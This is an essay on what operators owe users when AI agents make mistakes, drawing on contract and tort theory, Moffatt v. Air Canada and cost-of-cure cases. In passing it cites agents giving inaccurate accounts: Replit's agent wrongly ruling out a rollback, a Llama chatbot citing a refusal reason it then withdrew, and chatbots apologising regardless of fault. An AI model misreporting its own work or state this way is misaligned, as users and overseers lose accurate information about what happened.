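**Does it matter if the assistant is free?** Fuller and Perdue quote a 1920s debate among American lawyers about a nephew, Johnny, whose uncle promises him $1,000. Johnny buys a car for $500 because of the promise, and the uncle doesn't pay. Samuel Williston, who was drafting a summary of contract law, thought the uncle should owe $1,000, because a promise is either binding or not. Another lawyer, Coudert, thought $500 was enough. Fuller and Perdue doubted that their reasons for protecting expectations applied here, because Johnny hadn't passed up another bargain and the promise wasn't part of a trade. Later American guidance allows courts to limit the remedy for such promises as justice requires.

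A volunteer who gives away an agent is in some ways like the uncle. But most free assistants come from companies that offer them to attract customers or earn money in other ways. The operator in the ticket example collects a $20 commission even if the user pays it nothing. The assistant's price also makes no difference to what she gave up. If she would otherwise have changed the flight herself, she is $600 worse off whether the assistant was free or cost $200 a month.

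Goodin's planning argument suggests that the remedy should stop at reliance, although he uses "reliance" more broadly than contract lawyers do. On his view, a user who had planned nothing around the reclaimed $900 would have little claim to it.

Elizabeth Anderson disputes this in Chapman's collection. Goodin had suggested that governments insure bank deposits but not shares because savers can reasonably expect their deposits to be safe. Anderson points out that before deposit insurance, savers had no better reason to expect that banks would not fail. The insurance itself made it reasonable to plan around a bank account. She draws the same conclusion about unemployment insurance, which lets people in insecure jobs plan further ahead.

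Few people would sensibly let an unreliable agent handle an important booking, but more might if the operator guaranteed the outcome by agreeing to make good any failure. This is a strong reason to offer a guarantee in advance, but a weaker reason to impose one after a mistake, because a user who had no guarantee could not have relied on it.

The argument for delivering the intended outcome is strongest when the operator sells a defined service and the user had another way to get the same result. It is weaker for a speculative task that she would never have attempted alone. Even then, she can ask for a refund of her fee and compensation for any damage the agent caused.

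### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave Moffatt false information but did not agree to do anything for him. The case therefore tests whether someone can receive the outcome he was led to expect without having been promised it. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way, and the airline offered no evidence of a different figure. The Civil Resolution Tribunal added taxes and charges to that fare and compared the total with what he had paid.

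| Flight | Price paid | Bereavement fare with taxes and charges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $464.23 | $330.75 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 | $340.13 |
| Total | $1,640.36 | $969.48 | $670.88 |

The tribunal actually awarded $650.88 because it made two $10 arithmetic errors. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

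The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, a tort. The tribunal stated the usual measure of damages for this tort, which puts the injured person where he would have been if nobody had made the false statement. This resembles the reliance measure. But the tribunal awarded what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's statement had been true, which is the expectation measure.

The two may not be the same here. The tribunal accepted that he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare. Without the false statement, he might have stayed at home and kept his $1,640.36. But he took the flights, so a strict calculation of his loss would subtract their value. If they were worth their ordinary price, he lost nothing. If we instead use what they were worth to him, and suppose he would have paid $969.48 but not $1,640.36, he lost between zero and $670.88.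 The award is close to the top of that range.

The tribunal reached this result by calling $380 the "market value" of the bereavement fare. That is a strange use of the term, since the airline offered the fare only to people travelling because of a death or imminent death in the family.

A better justification for the award is what Moffatt lost by relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada's policy excluded only requests made after travel, so if the chatbot had given the correct rule, he could have applied before he flew and paid the lower fare. That would have put him in the same position as if the chatbot's answer had been true. Fuller and Perdue make this point about perfect markets, where reliance and expectation damages agree because the same benefit was available by another route. The tribunal made no finding that he would have applied in time, although he had phoned the airline about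 the discount on the day he booked his first flight.

The decision is a small-claims ruling, and Moffatt represented himself while an employee represented Air Canada, so it is weak authority for a general principle. It does suggest that a tribunal may, without finding any promise, give a user the outcome that a chatbot described. The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's apparent suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

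### Incomplete instructions

Fulfilment requires someone to know what the user intended, but instructions rarely specify everything. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest bed near a conference, and the agent books a $40 non-refundable bed in a shared dormitory. She has only ever stayed in private rooms. The cheapest private room nearby was $160 when the agent booked and now costs $190.

The agent did what she literally asked, but her past bookings show what she probably meant. If it had understood her, she would have a private room and would have spent $160. She has already spent $40, so to give her that outcome the operator should contribute:

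40 + 190 − 160 = $70

It should not give her the private room for $40, because no correct reading of her request would have produced that.

Sometimes the records don't show what the user intended. If she asked the agent to move her call with Sam, and she knows two people called Sam, a competent agent would have asked which one she meant. The agent can still ask now, and her answer will usually make that clear.

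A user's answer about what she would have chosen is less reliable once events have made one option look better. Suppose she told the agent to put $1,000 into a technology fund, and it left the money in cash. A year later, one such fund has risen by 30% and another has fallen by 10%. She may sincerely believe that she would have chosen the first. Evidence from before the prices moved, such as a record of her reading about one of the funds, should count for more than what she believes now.

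Courts often make the party that broke the contract bear the risk of uncertainty. In *Cessnock*, though, the majority tied this to uncertainty that the breach had caused. Here, some of the uncertainty comes from the user's vague instruction. It seems fair to give her the benefit of the doubt if the agent should have asked her to clarify and didn't, but not to assume that she would have picked the best fund on the market.

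### Trying again without repeating the harm

An agent that tries again to reach the original goal may cause the same harm twice. The third operation in *Sullivan* added to the patient's suffering and still did not give her the nose her surgeon had promised. Liang's chatbot kept claiming that the campus existed even after he challenged it. An agent that booked Saturday because it misread the user's calendar may well book Saturday again.

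The error is also evidence that the next attempt could fail. Suppose the right seat now costs $500, non-refundable, and attending the meeting is still worth $600. If p is the chance that the agent books correctly this time, buying the seat is worthwhile only if:

600p − 500 > 0

so p must be above about 83%. An agent that has just failed at the same task should not assume that it meets this standard until it, or someone else, has found the cause of the mistake.

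Paying more for a refundable seat can be the better choice. Suppose a correct booking is worth $600 to the user and the chance of getting it right is 80%. The $500 non-refundable seat has an expected value of 0.8 × 600 − 500 = −$20. A refundable seat costs $560, but the user can cancel a wrong booking at no cost if she checks the date before the refund period ends, so its expected value is 0.8 × (600 − 560) = $32. The agent should hold the refundable seat, show her the date and time, and ask whether the meeting is still at the same hour.

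## Why repair is owed, and what that implies for its aim

Restoration seems to be the right aim for a deleted photograph, and fulfilment for a missed booking. A theory of why anyone owes repair could explain this difference and help when the right aim is less obvious.

One possible reason for repair is prevention. Economic theorists of law, such as the American judge Richard Posner, see the duty to put wrongs right mainly as a way to make people take more care. On this view, the right payment is the one that produces the right amount of care, as in the earlier example of the $5 booking check. But a fine paid to the government could produce the same care and leave the user with nothing. Weinrib objects that deterrence cannot explain why the victim should receive the money. Gardner, in *What is Tort Law For?*, adds that a deterrent works only if people widely use it. If prevention were the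 only reason for repair, people would have less reason to repair their wrongs when fewer others did.

### Undoing a wrong without undoing an injury

*Corrective justice*, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, requires someone who wrongs another person to put the matter right between the two of them. In Weinrib's version, doing an injustice and suffering it are parts of a single event, so whatever justifies making the wrongdoer pay must also justify paying the victim. The remedy undoes that injustice as far as possible, and a court should not use it to pursue whatever seems best for the future. If an agent wastes $450 of a user's money, the operator should return it to her rather than pay it into her pension, even if the agent has noticed that she saves too little.

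Weinrib also holds that the nature of the right determines the nature of the remedy. Someone who owns a file has a right that others leave it alone, while someone who has paid for registration at a fair has a right to the registration. So under corrective justice, the aim of repair can vary with the right that was violated.

One objection is that money cannot undo a serious injury or bring back a dead relative. Ripstein (2007), in *As if it had never happened*, answers by separating wrongs from harms. Someone who cuts across a neighbour's lawn without permission wrongs the neighbour but does little or no harm, while a shop that attracts a rival's customers harms the rival without wronging anyone.

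On Ripstein's account, damages respond to the wrong. People have a right to certain means, which they can use for whatever purposes they choose, and a wrong does not change that right. If an agent spends $450 of a user's money without authority, she loses the money but keeps her right to have $450 at her disposal. Repayment gives her what she was entitled to all along, and in that respect it is as if the wrong had never happened. Ripstein accepts that suffering may remain. He also denies that paying for a wrong makes it permissible, so an operator can't do what it likes with users' accounts just because it gives refunds.

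The account is convincing for lost money but less so for family photographs, because a payment gives the user a different kind of means from the one she lost. If an agent reads her diary while searching for an address and nothing bad follows, the agent may well have wronged her, but the account seems to offer little because there is nothing to give back.

### The continuity thesis

Gardner thinks corrective justice needs further explanation, because we learn little from justifying a duty to correct wrongs by saying that it corrects them. He looks for that explanation in the duty the wrongdoer broke.

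He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but a student's emergency takes up most of the day. The father is right to help the student, but he must still take the children on the next suitable day, even though he has made no new promise. If this second duty had nothing to do with the first, it would be hard to explain why he owes the trip to these children, or why it should be to the beach. If there is no sunny day soon, a trip to the ice rink might do instead.

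An agent can be in a similar position if it holds back a user's rent because the landlord's bank details have changed and it suspects fraud. Holding the rent back is sensible, but once the agent has confirmed the new details, it should pay without the user having to ask again.

Gardner thinks the original duty does not survive the breach, but the reasons behind it do, and they give the wrongdoer a new duty. He calls this the *continuity thesis*. For example, a bus passenger who had to pay before the journey can no longer do so once it is over. But part of the reason for the duty was that the bus company should receive money for its services, and the passenger can still serve that reason by sending the fare afterwards. Psarras quotes Gardner's later description of what the new duty requires, "the best conformity with those reasons that is still available".

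The thesis gives a duty not to damage something a different target from a duty to deliver something:

| Broken duty | Reason for it | Best repair | Next best | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her photographs alone | She treasures them | Recover the files | Scan relatives' prints | Pay for the loss |
| Register her for a craft fair | She wants to run workshops there | Get her a late place | Find a similar fair | Pay what the fair would have earned her |

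The agent has a duty to leave the photographs alone because the user already has them and values them, so the repair that best serves that reason is to give them back. It has a duty to register her because she wants a place she doesn't yet have, so the best repair is to deliver that place late or in another form. Compensation is the last resort in both rows, but the amount should replace what she had in the case of the photographs, and what she was going to have in the case of the registration.

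This idea also helps with Fuller and Perdue's puzzle about why people should be compensated for something they never had. The purpose of the promise was to give it to them, and that purpose remains after the promise is broken. The idea does not explain why courts leave so many other promises unenforced.

The thesis fits the two flight cases well. The Instinct user had not asked for a cancellation, so the aim should be restoration. The user in the ticket example asked for a different flight, so the aim should be fulfilment.

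It also suggests a repair that does not appear among the five remedies in the ticket example. The reason for booking the 8 am seat was to earn the client's $600. If the client would accept a video call and pay the same fee, the user would finish with

−50 + 600 = $550

which is what the correct booking would have brought her, and the operator would pay nothing. If the client would pay only $400 for a call, the operator could make up the other $200. The agent should ask her before it contacts the client, who may not know that anything has gone wrong.

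Under the thesis, the operator sometimes owes less. If the client cancels the meeting for unrelated reasons, there is no longer any reason to get her there. A correct booking, if non-refundable, would have left her $50 worse off, as she is now.

All of this depends on knowing the original duty. If the operator promised only a competent attempt to recover a hotel deposit, the best remaining repair may be another competent attempt rather than the deposit itself. Under the thesis, a disagreement about the aim of repair becomes a disagreement about what the operator undertook to do. That is still progress, because an operator can state its undertaking before anything goes wrong.

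### Objections to continuity

In *Compensation and Continuity*, Steel (2020) distinguishes three views of what continues after a wrong. Weinrib argues that the original duty must continue, since otherwise a person could discharge a duty by breaking it, which is absurd. Ripstein holds that the victim's right survives its violation. Gardner holds that the reasons behind the duty continue.

It is hard to see how anyone can have a right to photographs that no longer exist. Weinrib answers that the wrongdoer and the owner remain connected through the lost object, but this nearly restates the claim. Gardner's version avoids the problem, because the reasons for protecting the photographs can still be reasons to scan a cousin's prints. Steel defends all three versions, if properly stated.

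If an agent's duty survives a failed task unchanged, the agent might simply resume the task, but if only the reasons for the duty survive, it has to check what would serve those reasons now. Checking is safer because the user's circumstances may have changed.

According to *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, which defends the thesis, the most widespread criticism of the thesis is that it fails to take the role of wrongdoing seriously. Critics include Goldberg and Zipursky, and the legal theorists Stephen Smith and Victor Tadros. For example, if an agent deletes one user's folder by accident and an operator deletes another's to hide evidence, the reasons for giving the folder back are the same in both cases, but the second user has more to complain about.

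In *Damages Without Duty*, Gardner responds to Smith's version of the criticism by pointing out that the wrong consists in failing to perform the original duty, and that this failure is what creates the new duty. This reply gives the wrong a role, but it does not account for the second user's extra complaint. Gardner could accept this, because in the abstract of *What is tort law for?* he presents continuity as at least part of the rationale for corrective justice and acknowledges that it leaves some things unexplained.

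Most mistakes agents make are more like the accidental deletion, and repair can be owed even for an innocent mistake. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a reviewer of Steel's article gives the example of someone who takes a farmer's peaches, honestly believing they were free, and bakes them into pies. The peaches can't be returned, so the baker must pay for them.

A rival theory does not rely on continuity. *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (Bedke, 2010) argues that in certain cases people have a single duty from the start, which they can meet either by not harming someone or by compensating for the harm. This explains why payment is owed for the deleted photographs. It supports fulfilment less well, because an agent that fails to reclaim $900 from a user's old phone bills has arguably not harmed her. It also makes paying for harm seem like one way of doing one's duty,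 which is the implication Ripstein wanted to avoid.

### Repair before anyone complains

According to Goldberg and Zipursky's *civil recourse theory*, a state that forbids revenge has to offer victims a lawful alternative, so it lets them bring claims against those who wronged them. On this theory, a wrong gives the victim a power to demand redress, which she can decide not to use. It does not immediately create a legal duty to repair the loss.

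*Corrective Justice as Making Amends* (Encarnacion, 2014) sets out the case against the view that tort law is only about repairing losses. Courts regularly award punitive damages, nominal sums and injunctions, which would be odd on that view. Some people who suffer losses through another's wrongful conduct also have no claim. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway employee's wrongful conduct led to a woman's injury, but the court found that the railway owed no duty to her in particular.

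Ripstein (2011) argues in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies* that civil recourse is part of corrective justice, not an alternative to it. If the right belongs to the victim, it makes sense for the law to let her decide whether to enforce it.

In *The Significance of a Civil Wrong*, Smith (2019) also rejects the idea that damages enforce an earlier duty, arguing that a wrong's only legal effect on the wrongdoer is a liability to certain court awards. He has pointed out elsewhere that paying a victim before a lawsuit does not normally end her claim unless she accepts the payment as a settlement, and he concludes that nobody could fulfil a duty to pay early.

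Gardner replies that people fulfil it every day by settling. They need the victim's agreement, but someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch also needs the friend to turn up. He notes that in some common-law countries interest on damages runs from the date of the wrong, which suggests that the money was due from then, even though nobody yet knew the amount. He also sees a good reason not to count payments that the victim has not accepted. Otherwise, a wrongdoer could quickly pay part of what she was owed and leave her with little reason to pursue the rest.

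If corrective justice or the continuity thesis is right, an agent that discovers a wrong booking at 2 am should start repairing it then, without waiting for the user to notice. If civil recourse theory is right, the operator does not yet have a legal duty to repair, and the user may later want something other than repair. The operator may still have a moral duty, and early help is useful, but the agent should not weaken her power to make a claim. It should keep its records and should not require her to give up the rest of what she might be owed to get a refund. Gardner's argument supports the same precautions. If a $50 credit appears in her account overnight and her loss turns out to be $600, the credit should not close the matter.

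Encarnacion proposes a compromise in which wrongdoers have a duty to make amends unless the victim does not want them to. Repair is the usual way to make amends but not the only one. This compromise suits agents, because a user who has just lost a folder may not want the same agent touching her other files. The agent could stop writing to the disk and prepare a recovery, then let her decide whether to run it.

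### Whose duty it is

On the continuity thesis, whoever had the original duty owes the repair, so an agent can owe repair only if it already owed the user something. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected the idea that a chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the Hangzhou court denied that AI is a legal subject. But legislators could change the law, so these rulings don't settle whether an agent could bear a duty at all.

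In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots are not moral agents. In their view, chatbots have no beliefs or intentions and cannot make plans or form the long-term relationships that moral agency requires. Part of their evidence is that many chatbots kept nothing from one conversation to the next. This evidence applies less well to an agent that remembers a user for months and carries out tasks over several days. Magnus and colleagues also cite the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think chatbots probably have internal states at least somewhat like beliefs.

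An agent has no money to pay a harmed user, so it is simpler to treat the agent as carrying out the operator's duty to repair the harm, much as a cashier who returns an overcharge carries out the shop's duty.

This usually leaves the aim of repair unchanged, because the user has the same right, for the same reasons, whoever acts. But it affects which repairs are possible. An agent acting alone could only offer the user an 8 am seat bought with her own card, while one acting for the operator could offer her $600. Under the continuity thesis, whoever owes the duty must provide the best repair still available, so if the duty were the agent's own, the user would be owed less. Ripstein describes gain-based damages as putting the wrongdoer back where it would have been without the wrong. The agent would have no gain to hand over, because only the operator earned the $20 commission.

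Some agents have no separate operator. If a user runs a free model on her own computer and nobody promised her anything, perhaps nobody owes her the cost of the wrong flight. She still has the same reasons for wanting to earn the fee, so the agent should still aim to repair the harm by looking for another seat or suggesting the video call, even if nobody owes her that repair.

### Compensation and apology

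Suppose the operator pays the user her $600. Goodin wrote that compensation serves to right what would otherwise be a wrongful injury. Gardner thinks this misdescribes tort law, where the injury is wrongful whether or not anyone pays for it.

In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm examines the claim that full compensation is enough for *moral repair*, meaning it rights the wrong as well as covering the loss. Replacing a stolen bicycle makes up for its loss but does not address the theft. If payment were always enough, a bully could keep mistreating someone as long as he paid each time.

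She concludes that compensation can be enough if it expresses regret, and she supports this with two cases. Members of the Bullingdon Club, a student dining society, reputedly wrecked restaurants after their annual dinners and paid generously for the damage. In the other case, a child who has broken an antique gramophone offers the owner an entire seashell collection. The shells are worth far less than the gramophone, but they express regret, which the club's payments did not. The examples are persuasive, although one could say that the child has just apologised without words.

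An operator's automatic refund is more like the club's payments. Nobody has to think about the user to issue it, and insurance may cover the cost. Hayenhjelm considers whether a generous payment could show regret, but points out that a sum large enough to be a real sacrifice is impractical for a big organisation that may wrong many people. She suggests that effort and sympathy can also show regret. An operator could find out what the missed meeting meant to the user and fix the fault that caused the wrong booking. If it pays $600 every time but doesn't fix the fault, users could fairly conclude that it sees the payments as a cost of doing business.

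Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot apologise at all. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a *categorical apology*, the weightiest kind, which typically has twelve features. These include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, having the standing to take the blame, feeling regret and committing to reform. A recorded apology on a bank's phone line has perhaps three or four of the twelve. Microsoft's Copilot produced several sympathetic sentences when a user told it that its wrong answer had cost $130, but Magnus and colleagues deny that there was any feeling behind them.

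Falling short of an ideal doesn't prove that something is not an apology, so showing that chatbots can't truly apologise takes further arguments. One is that apologising is an act, like an umpire making a call, and requires first-person attitudes that a chatbot only echoes from human writing. Another is that accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable and able to commit to behaving better. Chatbots also tend to say sorry whenever a user complains, whether or not they have made a mistake.

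Pretending that the apology is real does not help either. People can usefully treat a chatbot's statements as assertions, because they can learn about the world from reliable output. But pretending that the chatbot is sorry mostly adds to a fiction about it.

Designers could train a chatbot to apologise only for real mistakes, and Magnus and colleagues accept that better systems might also match the tone of an apology to the seriousness of the harm. The chatbot's lack of standing to apologise is harder to fix, but its operator can have that standing. The message on the phone line is a weak apology, but it comes from a bank that is responsible for the delay and could hire more staff. An operator can likewise take responsibility for a wrong booking and commit to preventing another.

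Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and collaborators, in which people judged a robot that apologised to be more competent and likeable. People who saw the service as a relationship responded particularly well to an apology, while those with a more utilitarian attitude responded better to compensation. An apology might therefore improve a user's opinion of an agent even if the agent has repaired nothing.

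### An accurate report

An apology is different from an accurate report of what went wrong. Magnus and colleagues point out that an apology can be sincere or insincere, but only the account of events behind it can be accurate or inaccurate. In the ticket example, the agent would give a useful report by telling the user that it bought a Saturday seat instead of the Friday 8 am one, that the $450 fare is non-refundable, and that the 8 am seat now costs $700. She could check each of these facts against a receipt or the airline's website, without having to believe that the agent is sorry or capable of being sorry.

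The cause of a mistake is harder to report accurately. One user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot refused, citing copyright among other reasons, then apologised and withdrew the explanation when the user objected. An agent should therefore label its account of the cause as a guess unless its records support it. It should treat claims about what can still be recovered the same way, since Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback.

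The agent has the records and can send a report within seconds. The operator can apologise later, once someone there has read the report and knows what the apology is for.

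## Legal rules for choosing a remedy when the aims conflict

On Gardner's theory, the best repair is the one that best serves the reasons behind the broken duty. Courts usually take a simpler approach, starting from a preferred remedy and departing from it for specific reasons, such as impossibility or excessive cost. International law and German law start from restoration in kind, while the common law starts from money damages.

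### International law

In 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, a region it had just acquired from Germany. Germany brought a claim for the companies that had owned and run the factory. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state which breaks the law should do what it can to "wipe-out all the consequences" of its act. Poland had to restore the business or, if that was impossible, pay its value.

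Trans-Lex, an online collection of international commercial law, reproduces part of the court's reasoning. A treaty prohibited Poland from taking such property. If Poland had owed only what it would for a lawful taking, breaking the treaty would have had the same financial result as obeying it. Similarly, if an operator's agent sells a user's bicycle without asking and the operator pays her only the market price, the unauthorised sale costs no more than an authorised one.

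The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, built a ranking on this principle in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. They provide for three forms of reparation:

- *Restitution* (article 35) means "to re-establish the situation which existed before the wrongful act was committed". A state owes it unless it is materially impossible or would involve "a burden out of all proportion to the benefit" of receiving restitution rather than money.
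- *Compensation* (article 36) covers financial damage, including proven loss of profits, "insofar as such damage is not made good by restitution".
- *Satisfaction* (article 37) is for injuries that neither restitution nor compensation can make good. The state might admit the breach, express regret or formally apologise.

The exceptions to restitution are narrow. A state cannot call restitution impossible just because it is legally or practically difficult, and the state may have to make special efforts to provide it. By that standard, an operator could not refuse to recover a deleted folder just because an engineer would need a day to do it. But other people's rights can make restitution impossible. In the *Forests of Central Rhodope* arbitration (1933), the arbitrator refused to order the return of the forests because third parties had acquired rights in them since the wrongful taking, their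 condition had changed, and the claimant had been entitled to only a share.

The disproportion must also be grave. If weighing the burden against the benefit gives no clear answer, the Commission favours the injured state.

Even so, the Commission acknowledges that restitution is often unavailable or inadequate, and that states probably seek compensation more than any other form of reparation. An injured state can usually choose compensation. In the *Corfu Channel* case, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice awarded Britain £700,087, the cost of replacing a destroyer that was beyond repair. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. The court declared that this had violated Albania's sovereignty, and treated the declaration itself as sufficient satisfaction.

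The Chorzów principle aims for the situation that would have existed without the wrongful act, but article 35 restores the situation that existed before it. The Commission chose the earlier situation because identifying it requires no guess about what would otherwise have happened. Compensation then covers what restitution leaves out, such as the loss of use an owner suffers when she gets her goods back after six months.

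### German law

Section 249 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, requires a person who owes damages "to restore the position that would exist" if the event that made them liable had not happened. This idea of restoration is broader than the one in article 35 because its baseline is counterfactual.

Under section 251, the person liable must pay money if restoration is impossible or insufficient, and may pay money if restoration is possible "only at disproportionate expense". Someone whose property is damaged can also ask for the cost of repair, so she does not have to hand her car over to the driver who crashed into it. German victims therefore often receive money, but the calculation starts from the cost of restoration, not the property's loss in value.

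In *BGHZ 115, 364*, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, allowed the owner to recover only the expenses that a sensible, business-minded person in her position would consider appropriate. For damaged cars, German courts allow repair costs of up to about 130% of the price of a comparable car, provided the owner actually has hers repaired and keeps using it.

MTH Partner's *Sales law in the event of disproportionately high defect removal costs* describes a dispute over a building with dry rot, in which the buyers asked for a further €499,728.86 after more repairs. The appeal court allowed the claim because the building would have been worth at least €600,000 without the defect. The Bundesgerichtshof set that ruling aside in 2014 and suggested, as a first guide, that repair costs are disproportionate if they exceed either the property's value without the defect or twice the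 loss of value that the defect causes.

Under the Code's exception for animals, the cost of treating an injured animal is not disproportionate merely because it far exceeds the animal's value. An owner can therefore recover a large vet's bill for a dog that nobody would buy. The same reasoning seems to apply to family photographs, but the exception does not mention them.

This omission matters because section 253 allows money for non-financial loss only where a statute provides for it. If restoring the photographs is disproportionately expensive, their owner may receive very little instead. A court that can compensate sentimental loss has less reason to worry about the point at which restoration becomes too expensive to require.

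### The common law and the adequacy of damages

English common-law courts mostly awarded money. A separate court, the Chancery, could order a defendant to do something, but normally only if money would be an inadequate remedy. Most common-law countries have since merged the two kinds of court but kept this limit. Under section 359 of the American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, courts will not order performance "if damages would be adequate to protect the expectation interest" (reproduced by Open Casebook).

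In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, Laycock (1990) reviewed more than 1,400 decisions and argued that this limit hardly ever decides a case. He found that judges recited the rule but treated damages as inadequate whenever the plaintiff couldn't use the money to replace exactly what she had lost. That covers almost everything except ordinary goods readily available on a market. When judges refused to make an order, they did so for other reasons, such as hardship to the defendant or the difficulty of supervising the work.

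If Laycock is right, an agent should ask whether money would let the user replace what she lost. With money that arrives in time, she could replace a seat on a flight that still has seats for sale, but not the only copy of her mother's letters.

*The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) gives reason to doubt that the rule is dead. It describes eleven cases, from nearly as many areas of law, in which the United States Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that damages would not be an adequate remedy. These cases came after Laycock's article, so they do not show that he misread the earlier ones, but they make it riskier for a lawyer to ignore the rule today. The Court could still revive the rule's language without changing the outcome of many ordinary disputes.

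Laycock has since become, with Richard Hasen, a reporter (lead drafter) of the remedies volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), the new American summary of this field. The Institute's members approved the volume on 18 May 2026, and the approved drafts represent the Institute's position until the official text appears. The volume covers only torts, so section 359 remains the Institute's rule for contracts.

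Section 2 of the new Restatement is titled "Restoring the Rightful Position (Make-Whole Relief)". *An Essay on Private Remedies* notes that "rightful position" is Laycock's own term. The American Law Institute's other published headings include "Replaceability; Difficulty of Measuring Damages", "Undue Hardship" and "Impracticality; Burden on Court". These separate headings fit Laycock's view that courts have several separate reasons for refusing an order, though headings alone do not show how much weight each reason carries.

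An early draft comment from 2020 in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* gives a practical reason why courts usually award money. Many torts happen suddenly or in secret, so the victim has no chance to ask a court to prevent them, and by the time a court is involved, it is usually too late to do anything else. The comment adds that returning property can reverse some torts. An agent that notices a wrong booking within minutes often has time to do more than pay compensation.

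### When putting it right costs more than the loss

The hardest conflicts arise when the promised result would be expensive to provide but add little to the value of what the person already has. Lawyers compare the *cost of cure*, the price of putting the work right, with the *loss of value*, which is how much less the defective result is worth.

In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a contract for a country house specified pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania. The builder mistakenly installed some pipe from other manufacturers that was just as good. Kent, the owner, discovered this months after he moved in, when most of the pipe was inside the walls, and refused to pay the last $3,483.46 of the price. Judge Cardozo, writing for a narrow majority of New York's highest court, accepted that an owner can normally recover the cost of completing the work, but made an exception where that cost is "grossly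 and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained". Kent could therefore deduct only the loss in the house's value, which was close to nothing. The dissenting judges thought he was entitled to the pipe he had specified, whatever his reasons for wanting it.

The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Ruxley Electronics v. Forsyth* (1995). Forsyth had ordered a swimming pool with a deep end of 7 feet 6 inches and received one of 6 feet 9 inches. The pool was still safe for diving, and the difference did not affect its value. A new pool would have cost £21,560, more than the original price. The Court of Appeal awarded him that sum, but the House of Lords considered rebuilding unreasonable and restored the trial judge's award of £2,500 for the pleasure he had lost.

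Two American cases about mining reached opposite results. In *Groves v. John Wunder Co.* (1939), a company took gravel from land near Minneapolis and promised to leave the ground level. It deliberately removed only the best gravel and left the ground rough. Levelling it would have cost more than $60,000, but the land would have been worth only $12,160 afterwards. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the company owed the cost of levelling. It reasoned that an owner may improve his land even when doing so makes no financial sense, and that a lower award would favour a contractor who had broken his promise on purpose.

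In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co.* (1962), a couple let a company mine coal on their farm on condition that it repaired the land afterwards, but the company didn't. The repairs would have cost about $29,000 and added $300 to the farm's value. A jury awarded $5,000, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court voted five to four to reduce this to $300. The majority treated the repairs as incidental to a contract that was mainly about coal. According to the dissent, the couple had refused to sign without the promise to repair the land.

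| Case | Cost of cure | Loss of value | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacob & Youngs* | Not stated, but it meant demolishing parts of a $77,000 house | Little or nothing | Nothing for Kent, who had to pay the builder |
| *Groves* | Over $60,000 | $12,160 at most | Cost of cure |
| *Peevyhouse* | About $29,000 | $300 | $300 |
| *Ruxley* | £21,560 | None | £2,500 |

### What moves a court towards cure

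An agent can produce a result like Forsyth's pool. Suppose a user pays $600 to have 4,000 scanned family photographs sorted and captioned. She asks for each caption to go inside the image file, so that relatives who receive a picture can see who is in it. The agent puts the captions in a separate spreadsheet and renames the images so that some captions are hard to match. An archivist would charge $2,000 to fix this. The archive has no market value in either form, but having it the way she asked was worth $300 to her.

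The cure is clearly expensive, but courts disagree about what to compare it with. The remedies scholar Dan Dobbs, quoted in Midpage's copy of *L Investments Ltd. v. Lynch*, observed that most American courts do not let repair costs exceed the loss of value. Several cap them at the property's full value before the damage. A decision from the West Virginia Judiciary (2023) allows home repairs to cost more than that if the cost is reasonable relative to the home's earlier value. None of these comparisons works for the archive, because its market value was always zero. The $300 is a better guide, and $2,000 is more than six times as much.

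In an Oregon decision on Justia, the court gave the difficulty and uncertainty of determining the loss of value as one reason to favour repair costs. This helps the user with the archive, since her $300 is only an estimate that she may have trouble proving.

Courts also ask whether the owner really wants the defect fixed. The trial judge in *Ruxley* found that Forsyth did not intend to build a new pool. He later promised to spend the money on one, but the House of Lords held that a promise made during a lawsuit could not turn an unreasonable expense into a loss. Judges care about intent because they seldom control how the winner spends the money, and an owner who collects the cost of a new pool but keeps the old one has made a profit.

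The ticket example has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the operator pays the user $700 for the 8 am flight and she stays at home, she finishes with

−50 + 700 = $650

which is $100 more than a correct booking would have brought her. The operator can avoid this by buying the seat. It then has no need to test her sincerity, although it should still check that she plans to travel.

An owner's personal purposes can justify repairs that would be wasteful for a business. A company that bought gravel land as an investment loses little if the land is worth little, but a family may want its garden back whatever the market price. According to Butler (2016), American courts sometimes award more than the loss of value when an owner has a "personal reason" for restoring the property. They first did so for damaged land and later for buildings. Lord Mustill argued in *Ruxley* that householders often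 want things that add nothing to a property's price, and that a court should not treat the loss of such things as no loss.

The two mining cases don't follow this pattern. The commercial landowner recovered the full cost of levelling, while the couple with the farm received $300. One explanation is that the Minnesota court cared more about the contractor's bad faith. *Peevyhouse* is still hard to defend. The couple had insisted on the repairs, which is good evidence that they cared about them, and the company knew when it signed that it would have to make them.

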